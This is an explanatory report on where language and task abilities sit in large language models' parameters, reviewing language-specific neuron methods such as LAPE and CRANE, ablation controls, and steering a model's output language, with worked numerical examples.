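# Locating language and task abilities in the parameters of large language models, and whether separating parameters by function helps

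## What would it mean for an ability to sit in particular parameters?

A large language model predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it uses billions of stored numbers, called parameters, to calculate a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps to make the training text more probable. The same parameters are then used for French, Chinese, arithmetic and computer code, and in ordinary training nobody assigns particular parameters to particular languages or tasks. To find out whether some parameters specialise anyway, researchers record which parts of a model are active on which text, switch parts off, and measure what the model then does worse. Much of this work concerns language-specific neurons, small units that are active mainly on text in one language or a few.

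If a model's French depended on a known and separate set of parameters, a developer could repair or remove it without affecting the model's other abilities. The same would apply to an ability that a developer does not want in a public model, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a weapon. Researchers could also understand the model more easily by studying one part at a time. If instead every ability draws on nearly every parameter, repairing one ability risks damaging many others, and studying the model part by part yields little.

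### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction to every token's vector and adds it, so that the vector at any depth equals the original plus everything the layers so far have contributed. This running hidden state, also known as the residual stream, is the channel through which earlier layers affect later ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write one layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling):

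h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + FFN(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own weights, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on and what it copies from them. The feed-forward layer (FFN) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

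Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out. Their output is a sum with one term per neuron:

FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the incoming vector. The vector kᵢ holds the weights that feed neuron i, and the product kᵢ · x is large when x resembles kᵢ. A common choice for the function σ turns negative numbers into zero. The result, aᵢ, is the neuron's activation, which scales vᵢ, the vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state. The formula omits constant terms. In the gated layers of many newer models, aᵢ is a product of two such quantities, but the sum keeps its form. A neuron is thus a pair of weight vectors, and *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) defines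 it the same way. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, each vector has 1,024 numbers, so each neuron has 2,048 parameters. That model has 16 layers with 4,096 neurons in each.

The parameters kᵢ and vᵢ stay fixed after training, while the activation aᵢ changes with every token. Saying that French sits in a neuron is a claim about parameters, but much of the evidence comes from activations. Activity alone does not narrow down the neurons much, because a typical input in Geva and colleagues' model activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer.

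Researchers have assigned abilities to units of very different sizes. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, has 28 layers, 672 attention heads and 229,376 neurons. Some models also have experts, which are larger than a neuron and smaller than a layer. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces one large feed-forward network with many small ones, the experts, and a small trained router picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by a weight from the router. Each expert has its own neurons, so the formula above still holds inside it. A subnetwork is any chosen set of parameters, possibly scattered across many layers.

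### Decodable, necessary, detachable

Saying that a model "has French in" some part does not distinguish between three claims of different strength. Information about French may be *decodable* from the part, meaning that a simple classifier, or probe, can read it from the activations. The part may be *necessary* for French, meaning that switching it off damages the model's French more than switching off a random part of the same size. French may also be *detachable* there, meaning that removing the part removes the model's French and leaves other abilities nearly intact.

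An invented layer with three neurons shows how much these can differ. Its output is one number, the score that the model gives to the correct next word.

| Neuron | Activation on French | Activation on English | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score is 2×0 + 3×1 + 1×1 = 4 on French text and also 4 on English text. A probe that checks whether neuron A exceeds 1 distinguishes the two languages without error, so the language is decodable from A. But switching A off leaves both scores at 4, whereas switching off B or C at random lowers the French score by 2 points on average. A is therefore not necessary for French, and removing it does not detach French from English. Neuron B is necessary, because switching it off lowers the French score by 3 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for A and C. But this also lowers the English score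 by 3 points, and no other choice of neurons in this layer removes French while sparing English.

Trained models show the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the bracket opened last. A probe could read the nesting depth from the hidden state, but deleting the directions it used did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. When the researchers blocked the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading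 but not the model's behaviour.

However, a zero drop is weaker evidence than it looks. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicated that the attention step does use the depth information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains how such results can arise. Suppose a layer stores the same fact in two coordinates and the probe uses only one. Deleting that coordinate disables the probe, but a new probe can read the fact from the other coordinate, and the model may be able to as well. In every case Jiang tested, a new probe recovered the original accuracy after the cut. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance. After these deletions, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy on the task, while random cuts of equal size removed under 3 percent. Necessity in the sense used here therefore applies to a part of the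 model, and a model may work without one copy of some information but still depend on that information.

### Switching a part off

Ablation means switching off a part of the model to see what fails. Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes the term aᵢvᵢ from the sum, which has the same effect as deleting the neuron's parameters. This equivalence connects a measurement on activations to a claim about parameters. Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with its average over some reference text.

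The choice between zero and mean ablation matters for a neuron whose activation is, for example, always close to 5. Later layers have adapted to that constant. Zero ablation removes both the constant and the small variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains this distinction for attention heads. Zeroing even an irrelevant part can therefore give later layers inputs outside their normal range, which is why *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) treats zero ablation as the harsher test. Li and Janson (2024) offer another option in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, which is to search for the constant that does the least harm. How much the choice affects the results depends on the model. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), zero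 and mean ablation gave almost the same pattern of damage in five of seven models (correlations of 0.988 or more), whose average activations lie near zero. The correlation was 0.54 in GPT-2, where average activations are often not near zero.

Those experiments also show why ablation needs a random control. The researchers picked out the 1 percent of units most closely tied to a grammatical rule and ablated them to their means. Accuracy fell by 7.88 percent on average. Random units cost 5.82 percent, so most of the damage came from cutting anything at all. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the control into their measure:

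necessity = (accuracy with a random set off − accuracy with the chosen set off) / accuracy of the intact model

The random set has as many parts as the chosen one, and of the same kinds.

For languages the usual yardstick is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, as if the model were choosing blindly among four tokens. Damage is the rise in loss under ablation. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, subtract the loss under a random ablation of the same size and arrange the results in a table. An invented two-by-two case, in nats:

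| Neurons switched off | Damage to French | Damage to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for French | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Chosen for Chinese | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Each row is one intervention and each column one ability. The diagonal shows the damage to the targeted abilities, and the other cells show the damage to the rest. Losing the French neurons multiplies perplexity on French by about 7.4 and on Chinese by only 1.1, so French is approximately detachable here. If all four numbers were near 2, both sets of neurons would be necessary for both languages, and neither language would be detachable. If all four were near zero, the chosen neurons would matter no more than random ones. Some papers condense such a table into the ratio of diagonal to off-diagonal damage. That ratio can become enormous just because the off-diagonal damage is close to zero, so the average diagonal damage and average off-diagonal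 damage are more informative.

Testing only the ability of interest can identify the wrong part of a model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off five attention heads that their method had linked to mathematics, out of 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. Average accuracy on two mathematics tests fell by about 50 percentage points, while accuracy on a set of general tests fell by 1 point. Switching off a single head in one of the earliest layers lowered mathematics accuracy by 81 points, but it also lowered accuracy on the general tests by 38 points. Without that head, the model often repeated itself, which suggests that the head supports coherent output of any kind.

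The size of the unit affects the answer too. Li and Subramani compared six tasks in five models, first using attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as units. Most of the sets they found passed the necessity test. But ablating a task's own set lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 points more than ablating another task's set, depending on how they had scored the units. With single neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points. The neurons were less consistent across a task's examples, though. Those that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4 percent of the neurons that mattered for a typical example.

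### Polysemantic neurons and modules

One reason abilities are hard to locate in individual neurons is that a single neuron can take part in several unrelated functions. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing its activation alters the model's behaviour on both. The usual explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Geva and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in the 25 text fragments that most activated each of 160 neurons, and the annotators found an average of 3.6 per neuron. This does not prove that the neurons are polysemantic, because several patterns may belong to one function, but few of them can have had just one simple trigger.

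Suppose a neuron responds to both French verb endings and chess notation, and removing it harms both abilities. If a researcher selects neurons by comparing French text with Chinese, then measures the damage only on those two languages, the neuron will appear specific to French because the researcher never tested chess. Whether an ability counts as detachable therefore always depends on which abilities the researcher measures. Conversely, a single feature may correspond to a combination of many neurons, each contributing a little, so that no short list of neurons captures it.

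A module is a group of parameters that mainly serves one function and depends little on other groups. Zhang and colleagues require individual neurons to specialise and neurons with the same specialty to fall into the same group. Independence from other groups is a further requirement, which a detachable part need not meet. Bair and colleagues found that the heads specific to a task were necessary but not sufficient for it. Removing them destroyed the ability, but the model also performed poorly when the researchers kept those heads and switched off most of the others.

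Developers can build modules into a model by fixing in advance which parameters may serve which function. Modules can also form during ordinary training without being designed, which is called implicit modularity. A probe cannot establish implicit modularity, since Armstrong and colleagues found that academic subjects could be decoded in models from which only languages and computer code could be detached.

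## How are language-specific neurons found?

Researchers usually find language-specific neurons by running text in several languages through a model and comparing how active each neuron is for each language. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score based on this comparison, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which many later studies have reused or modified.

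### Counting how often a neuron is active

Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model. For every neuron they recorded the share of tokens on which its activation was above zero. Call this share pₖ for language k. They then divided each neuron's shares by their sum and took the entropy of the result:

qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + … + p_L)

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + … + q_L ln q_L)

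Here L is the number of languages. The entropy is zero if the neuron is active in only one language, and reaches its maximum, ln L, if it is equally active in all of them.

For example, a neuron might be active on 60 percent of French tokens, 3 percent of Chinese tokens and 2 percent of Japanese tokens. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.65, gives 0.923, 0.046 and 0.031. These values contribute 0.074, 0.142 and 0.107 to the entropy, so the neuron's LAPE is 0.32. A neuron equally active in all three languages would have a LAPE of ln 3, or 1.10.

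The score depends only on the proportions between the rates, so a neuron with rates of 0.006, 0.0003 and 0.0002 also scores 0.32, although it is almost never active. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues required a neuron's rate to exceed a threshold in at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all the rates in the model, which was 0.515 in the largest model. From the neurons that passed, they kept those with the lowest entropy, up to 1 percent of all the neurons in the model. Each of these counts as specific to every language in which its rate exceeds the threshold, which can be more than one.

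The researcher sets that 1 percent, so it doesn't measure how many neurons are language-specific. Ranking neurons and keeping those with the lowest scores will produce a list for almost any model, however little the model separates its languages. The list also depends on which languages the researcher compares. If English is the only Germanic language in the set, a neuron that is active on all Germanic languages will look specific to English.

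### The results in LLaMA-2 and BLOOM

The main experiments used LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and the experiments used its versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. BLOOM is an older open model with a more even mix of training languages. The languages tested were English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and, for LLaMA-2 only, Japanese. English made up 89.7 percent of LLaMA-2's training data, and none of the other six reached 0.2 percent.

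LLaMA-2 70B has 2.29 million neurons, of which LAPE selected about 23,000, mostly in the first and last layers. English had only 836, while the other languages each had between 4,980 (Vietnamese) and 6,154 (Spanish). These counts add up to about 34,500, so a selected neuron belongs to one and a half languages on average. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons.

Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with other ways of choosing 1 percent of the neurons or parameters in LLaMA-2 7B. One alternative chose neurons that were active on more than 95 percent of a language's tokens. Another kept the entropy formula but used average activations instead of activation rates. They also trained copies of the model, each on instructions in one language, and looked for parameters that changed little in one or two languages and a lot in the rest. For each method, they switched off the chosen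 neurons or parameters and measured the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text. With LAPE, perplexity rose mainly in the intended language. With average activations, switching off the Indonesian neurons also raised perplexity in Spanish. The remaining methods, including a random choice, showed no clear pattern by language.

They also tested whether LLaMA-2 70B could still answer questions. GPT-4 graded its answers to translated open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10:

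| Neurons switched off | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.42 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 | 3.59 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 | 3.34 |
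| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 2.74 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 3.59 |
| Indonesian | 3.67 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 2.84 |

The model did worst in each language when that language's neurons were turned off. Turning off the Chinese neurons lowered the score for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while turning off random neurons lowered it by only 0.12 points. In one example, the model answered a question written in Simplified Chinese with a mixture of Traditional characters and English phrases.

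Switching off one language's neurons also harmed other languages. Switching off the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, and switching off the Spanish neurons harmed French almost as much as switching off its own. On average, switching off a language's own neurons lowered its score by 1.38 points more than the random control did, and switching off another language's neurons lowered it by 0.62 points more. The neurons therefore look necessary for their languages, but the languages are far from detachable. The grades are also a coarse measure. The intact model scored below 4.5 in every language, and random ablation alone moved some scores by about a quarter of a point.

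Later tests cast doubt even on the pattern of necessity. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) selected neurons by a different score and found a clean separation between English and Chinese in both directions in only 5 of 17 models.

### Ranking neurons by how well they identify a language

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) treated each neuron as a detector for one language. They collected 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of each text. To find French neurons, they sorted all 3,000 texts by each neuron's average and checked whether the French texts ranked highest.

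Their measure was average precision. Suppose two of six texts are French, and ranking the texts by a neuron's activation puts the French ones first and third. At the first French text, 1 of 1 texts so far is French, and at the second, 2 of 3 are. The neuron's score is the average of 1 and 0.67, which is 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1. In the real data, one text in six is French, so a neuron unrelated to French would score about 0.17.

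For each language, they took the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. A very low score is also informative because it means that the neuron's activation is reliably lower on French, for example, than on other languages. They define a neuron more broadly than this report does, so their lists include other values computed inside the layers. They counted 1.36 million neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, while Tang and colleagues counted 352,000 hidden units of feed-forward layers.

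In XGLM 564M, a small multilingual model, any two languages shared between 21 and 93 of their 2,000 language-specific neurons, less than 5 percent. French shared more neurons with Chinese than with Spanish. This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that removing French neurons badly damaged a model's Spanish. The models differ, but the selection rules probably matter too. The rule used for XGLM favors neurons that distinguish one language from all the others, while LAPE also selects neurons that are active in two.

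Both methods select for decodability, and only the interventions that follow can show whether the model uses the neurons.

### Why LAPE finds so few English neurons

Tang and colleagues suggested that LLaMA-2 needs few neurons specific to English because English dominates its training data. The low-scoring neurons in the experiments of Kojima and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that LAPE may miss neurons that mark English by having unusually low activations. In many newer models the function σ lets small negative values through, so activations below zero still differ from one another, but LAPE ignores those differences. For example, if a neuron is always below zero on English and always above zero on six other languages, its rates are 0 for English and 1 for the rest. Its entropy is then ln 6, or 1.79, which is close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages, so LAPE would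 discard it even though it perfectly separates English from the others.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares the whole range of activations. For every pair of languages, the researchers measured how much a neuron's two activation distributions overlap. They divided the languages into two groups to minimize the overlap between the groups, and selected the neuron if little overlap remained. They assigned the neuron to the language or languages in the smaller group.

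LAPE, run on the same models for comparison, found 61 English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 45 in SmolLM3 3B and 90 in Qwen3 4B, and between 241 and 1,057 for each of the other languages. The new method found 188, 152 and 120 English neurons in these models, and between 63 and 72 percent of them had a negative average activation on English text. In Llama 3.1 8B, its count for English was close to its count for Vietnamese, which was 199.

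When the researchers replaced the activations of the newly found English neurons with their average on other languages, the loss on English rose by 1.47 nats in Llama 3.1 8B. Setting the same neurons to zero raised it by only 0.01 nats, because their activations on English text are already near zero. LAPE's 61 English neurons had almost no effect under either treatment (0.004 nats). The shortage of English neurons therefore results at least partly from counting positive activations.

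The same method assigned 93 percent of the Chinese-related neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to groups of languages, most often to Chinese and Japanese together. Replacing the activations of the 232 neurons specific to that pair raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Replacing those of the 27 neurons specific to Chinese alone had almost no effect.

LAPE has a further limitation in gated layers, where a neuron's full activation is the product of two quantities. LAPE uses the sign of only one, the gate. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so its sign gives almost no information about the language. When the researchers applied LAPE to the product, it lost most of its ability to pick neurons that matter for one language.

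### The same pattern in later models

LAPE gives similar results in models newer than those of the 2024 experiments. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied it to 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and two versions of Aya Expanse, a model designed for multilingual use. In Llama 3.1 they also found fewer neurons for English (61) than for French (269), Chinese (681) or Tibetan (1,492). Related languages shared many neurons. For example, 290 of the 420 Swedish neurons were also among the 431 Danish ones. Most of the neurons were in the later layers, without the concentration in the first layers that the 2024 studies had reported.

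Zeroing a similar number of neurons can do very different amounts of damage in different models. According to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, zeroing LAPE's 822 French neurons in Llama 3.1 8B raised the loss on French by 0.12 nats, or about 13 percent in perplexity. In Qwen3 4B, zeroing 667 French neurons raised it by 1.46 nats, which multiplies perplexity by more than four. In Llama 3.1 70B and Aya 23 8B, each language also depended most on its own neurons.

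### Steering the output language

Researchers can also turn language-specific neurons on. Tang and colleagues did this in LLaMA-2, which often replied in English to questions in other languages. While the model wrote its answer, they raised the activations of the neurons for the question's language to their average for that language. The share of answers in the language of the question rose from 40 to 99 percent for Indonesian and from 60 to 97 percent for Vietnamese. GPT-4's grades for answer quality rose slightly in five of the six languages and fell slightly in Vietnamese. In another example, they turned off the Spanish neurons, turned on the Chinese ones and got a fluent Chinese answer to a Spanish question.

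Kojima and colleagues set their 2,000 neurons to the median values for the target language and had the models generate text without a prompt. Averaged over six languages, the share of texts in the target language rose from 9 to 88 percent in XGLM 564M and from 12 to 93 percent in BLOOM 1.7B, but only from 15 to 36 percent in LLaMA-2 7B. This may be partly because 2,000 neurons are about 0.15 percent of the neurons in LLaMA-2, compared with about 0.9 percent in XGLM. For some languages, only one half of the list was effective. Setting the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons for Chinese in BLOOM produced Chinese text 1 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the 1,000 lowest-ranked. Setting more than about 10,000 neurons badly degraded the text.

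In a second experiment, the models had to translate English into "a target language" that the prompt did not name. Forcing the German neurons on made LLaMA-2 7B write German in 66 percent of cases, up from none. The output was real translation, and BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to a reference translation, rose from 2.6 to 17.7. XGLM did worse and tended to output the word "Deutsch". When the prompt did name a language, the neurons mostly lost their influence. LLaMA-2 still wrote German when asked to, even with the Spanish or Japanese neurons forced on. Forcing the German neurons on when the prompt already requested German made the translations worse, lowering BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4. Only the Chinese neurons could override an instruction, turning requests for Japanese into Chinese text 96 percent of the time.

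Gurgurov and colleagues looked for a gentler intervention. Instead of replacing an activation, they added the neuron's average for the target language to it, which preserves some of the variation that comes from the context. They put six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", to Llama 3.1 8B in each of 21 languages and tried to force an answer in another language:

| Intervention on the top 5 percent of neurons | Answers in the target language |
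|---|---|
| Replace activations of target-language neurons | 32.8% |
| Replace, and switch off source-language neurons | 42.8% |
| Add to activations of target-language neurons | 43.3% |
| Add, and switch off source-language neurons | 55.4% |

Languages that are common in training data, such as German, Japanese and Chinese, were easier to force than rare ones.

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher success rate, over 90 percent, but on a weaker test. The researchers gave versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3 incomplete factual sentences and compared the probability of the answer in the original language with that of its translation. They counted any shift towards the translation as a success, even if the original answer remained more probable. By this measure, setting the English neurons to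 *zero* also moved the models from Indonesian towards English in 84 to 100 percent of cases. Many of those neurons are probably slightly negative on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero raises their values. Strengthening a language's neurons changed average accuracy on three tests of reasoning and knowledge by about a point at most when the test was in the same language, but lowered it by up to 7 points on tests in other languages.

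Steering a model into English works much better than steering it out of English. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, LAPE's neurons switched Llama 3.1 8B from other languages into English 97 percent of the time, but from English into other languages only 1 percent. Using English neurons with negative activations, which LAPE misses, raised the success rate out of English to 75 percent. This is consistent with an earlier finding by Gurgurov and colleagues that Llama 3.1 still answered many English questions in English after LAPE's English neurons were switched off. When the model did change language, it answered in other common languages, such as Spanish, French or Russian.

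*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports many language-specific neurons throughout the model studied, but none that controls the output language by itself. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) has the related aim of changing the language a model starts writing in by default.

Methods that don't target individual neurons can also change a model's output language. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares several techniques for controlling the output language of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Its score, out of 100, combines whether the model writes in the right language with whether its answer is relevant. Steering through LAPE neurons scored 80.1 on average. A simpler method, which adds the difference between the model's average hidden states in two languages to its hidden state, scored 84.5. Asking the model to use the language scored about 67, partly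 because the model often ignored a request for English when the question was in another language.

The averages hide failures on languages that are rare in training data. For Tibetan, LAPE steering scored 7.6, while an explicit request scored 34 to 38. Yet in the base version of the same model, Tibetan had more LAPE neurons than any of the other 20 languages. Having many neurons that respond to a language therefore doesn't mean that the model can write it well, or that activating them will make it do so.

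## Are those neurons needed for the language, or only active with it?

A neuron can be active on Vietnamese text without contributing to the model's Vietnamese. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, raise this objection to LAPE, which selects neurons by how often they are active. They propose selecting neurons by their contribution to the model's output, then switching them off to see whether the model gets worse at that language. Their experiments use LLaMA-2 7B and three languages: English, Chinese and Vietnamese.

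### Tracing the output back to neurons

CRANE uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a score computed from the model's output on a text and works backwards through the layers. At each step it divides the score among the parts that produced it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. If two neurons contributed 7 and 3 to a score of 10, they receive 7 and 3 units of relevance, which the method then divides among the parts that fed into them. Each neuron gets one relevance value per text, and so a distribution of values over many texts in a language.

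Le and Li then look for neurons whose relevance is unusually concentrated in one language. Their measure is kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here R is a neuron's relevance on one text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R across all texts. Kurtosis is high when most texts give nearly the same relevance and a few give a very different one. For example, a neuron with relevance 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of 98, while a neuron with relevance 1 on half the texts and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of 1. Le and Li rescale the values within each layer and select neurons whose values exceed a threshold for the target language, favouring those with low values for the other languages.

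Kurtosis is an odd way to judge which neurons are needed for a language. Multiplying all of a neuron's relevance values by a thousand doesn't change their kurtosis, and a neuron that contributes steadily to every Vietnamese sentence has low kurtosis. Le and Li use kurtosis only to pick candidate neurons, so their argument depends on what happens when they set those neurons to zero.

### What the ablations show

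They tested the model with a multiple-choice exam in each language: MMLU for English, C-Eval for Chinese and the Vietnamese part of Belebele, a reading test. For comparison, they also switched off the same number of neurons chosen by LAPE or at random. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
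| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| Random, as many as for English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Random, as many as for Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |
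| Random, as many as for Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |

The score in the last column, LangSpec-F1, combines two quantities:

precision = drop in the target language / (drop in the target language + largest drop in another language)

recall = drop in the target language / accuracy of the intact model in that language

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Turning off CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy in Vietnamese from 37.22 to 22.33 percent, a drop of 14.89 points. The largest drop among the other languages was in English, from 45.79 to 35.17 percent, or 10.62 points. Precision is 14.89 / (14.89 + 10.62) = 0.58, and recall is 14.89 / 37.22 = 0.40, which gives a score of 0.47. LAPE's Vietnamese neurons score zero because Vietnamese accuracy rose slightly when they were turned off.

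These results support part of Le and Li's claim. Switching off the Vietnamese or English neurons damaged the matching language far more than switching off random neurons did, so by this test they are necessary for those languages. The test does not show the same for the Chinese neurons. Switching them off lowered Chinese accuracy by 1.6 points, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 3.1. Their score of 0.08 is below the random control's 0.15, and switching them off harmed Vietnamese more than twice as much as Chinese.

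None of the three languages could be removed without harming another, either. Disabling the Vietnamese neurons lowered the model's English score by 10.6 points, almost as much as disabling the English neurons did (11.0). Le and Li describe the neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it. That fits the Vietnamese results, but the precision score of 0.58 makes the neurons look more selective than they were, since equal damage to two languages would already give 0.50.

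Correct guesses make these results harder to interpret. All three exams offer four options, so guessing gets about 25 percent. The intact model scored only 12 points above that in Vietnamese and 10 in Chinese. Without the Vietnamese neurons, it did no better than guessing in Vietnamese, but it also lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing in Chinese and half in English. The score for each set of neurons doesn't correct for guessing, so a mask that reduced the model to guessing in all three languages would still score 0.53 for English and 0.35 for Vietnamese. CRANE's English neurons scored lower than that, and only its Vietnamese neurons scored higher.

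Better evidence comes from LLaMA-2 7B Chat, a version of the model that Meta trained further to hold conversations. Le and Li switched off the neurons they had found in the original model and had GPT-4o grade written answers from 1 to 10. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese grade from 7.0 to 4.9 and the English grade by less than 0.1, but it also lowered the Chinese grade by 1.3. Switching off the English neurons lowered the English grade by 2.0 and the Vietnamese grade by 3.8. Le and Li don't report a comparison with switching off randomly chosen neurons in this model.

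LAPE's failure in these experiments is hard to reconcile with other results. Switching off the Chinese neurons LAPE identified in the chat model lowered the Chinese grade by only 0.1 points, whereas Tang and colleagues recorded a drop of 1.8 points in LLaMA-2 70B. The model's size, the languages used to compute LAPE and the number of neurons switched off could all contribute to the difference. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that setting LAPE's Japanese neurons to zero in Llama 3.1 8B raised the loss on Japanese by 1.72 nats. LAPE therefore finds neurons that matter in some models and languages, but low entropy doesn't guarantee that a neuron matters.

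### Comparing whole distributions of activations

The distribution-aware method from September 2026 also selects neurons by their activations. Its measure of overlap between two languages k and m is the area that a neuron's two activation distributions share:

overlap(k, m) = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_m(v)) dv

Here p_k(v) is the density of activation value v on text in language k. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. If a neuron's activations were spread evenly between 0 and 2 on French and between 1 and 3 on Spanish, the overlap would be 0.5.

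The researchers' seven languages can be split into two groups in 63 ways. For each neuron, they chose the split with the smallest maximum overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, they selected the neuron if this maximum was at most about 0.40.

Switching off a French neuron meant replacing its activation with its average on the other six languages. Averaged over the seven languages, this did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron on Wikipedia text as the same treatment of LAPE's neurons. Switching off the 2,972 neurons assigned to a single language raised the loss in that language by an average of 1.20 nats, and in the other languages by 0.006. Switching off LAPE's 4,587 neurons raised the loss in the intended language by 0.57 nats.

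Part of this advantage comes from the English neurons that LAPE misses. Leaving English out reduces the ratio from 4.9 to about 3.6. The advantage also depends on the replacement value. When the researchers set the neurons to zero, the new method's advantage per neuron shrank to about 2.4, and LAPE's larger set did slightly more total damage.

To check whether moving any neuron far from its normal value would do similar harm, the researchers moved the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. The loss rose by 0.013 nats, equally in the target language and the others, so the damage depends on which neurons they changed.

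It is less clear whether the model needs these neurons, especially for English, since setting the English neurons to zero had almost no effect. The model can apparently process English text without them, but it works badly when their activations are replaced with ones that signal another language. Such a replacement experiment can therefore measure confusion about the language as well as a missing ability.

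The damage was also much larger for predicting text than for understanding it. A rise of 1.20 nats more than triples perplexity. But on Belebele, the same test that Le and Li used for Vietnamese, accuracy in the target language fell by only 4.9 points from an average of 47.0. The model kept 78 percent of its advantage over guessing, and its average accuracy in the other languages did not change. On a set of school mathematics problems that required written solutions in the target language, accuracy fell by 9.4 points. The neurons seem to matter more for producing a language than for reading it. CRANE's Vietnamese neurons had a much stronger effect on reading, but targeting them also did considerable damage to the model's English. The two experiments used different models, so they can't show which method would work better on the same model.

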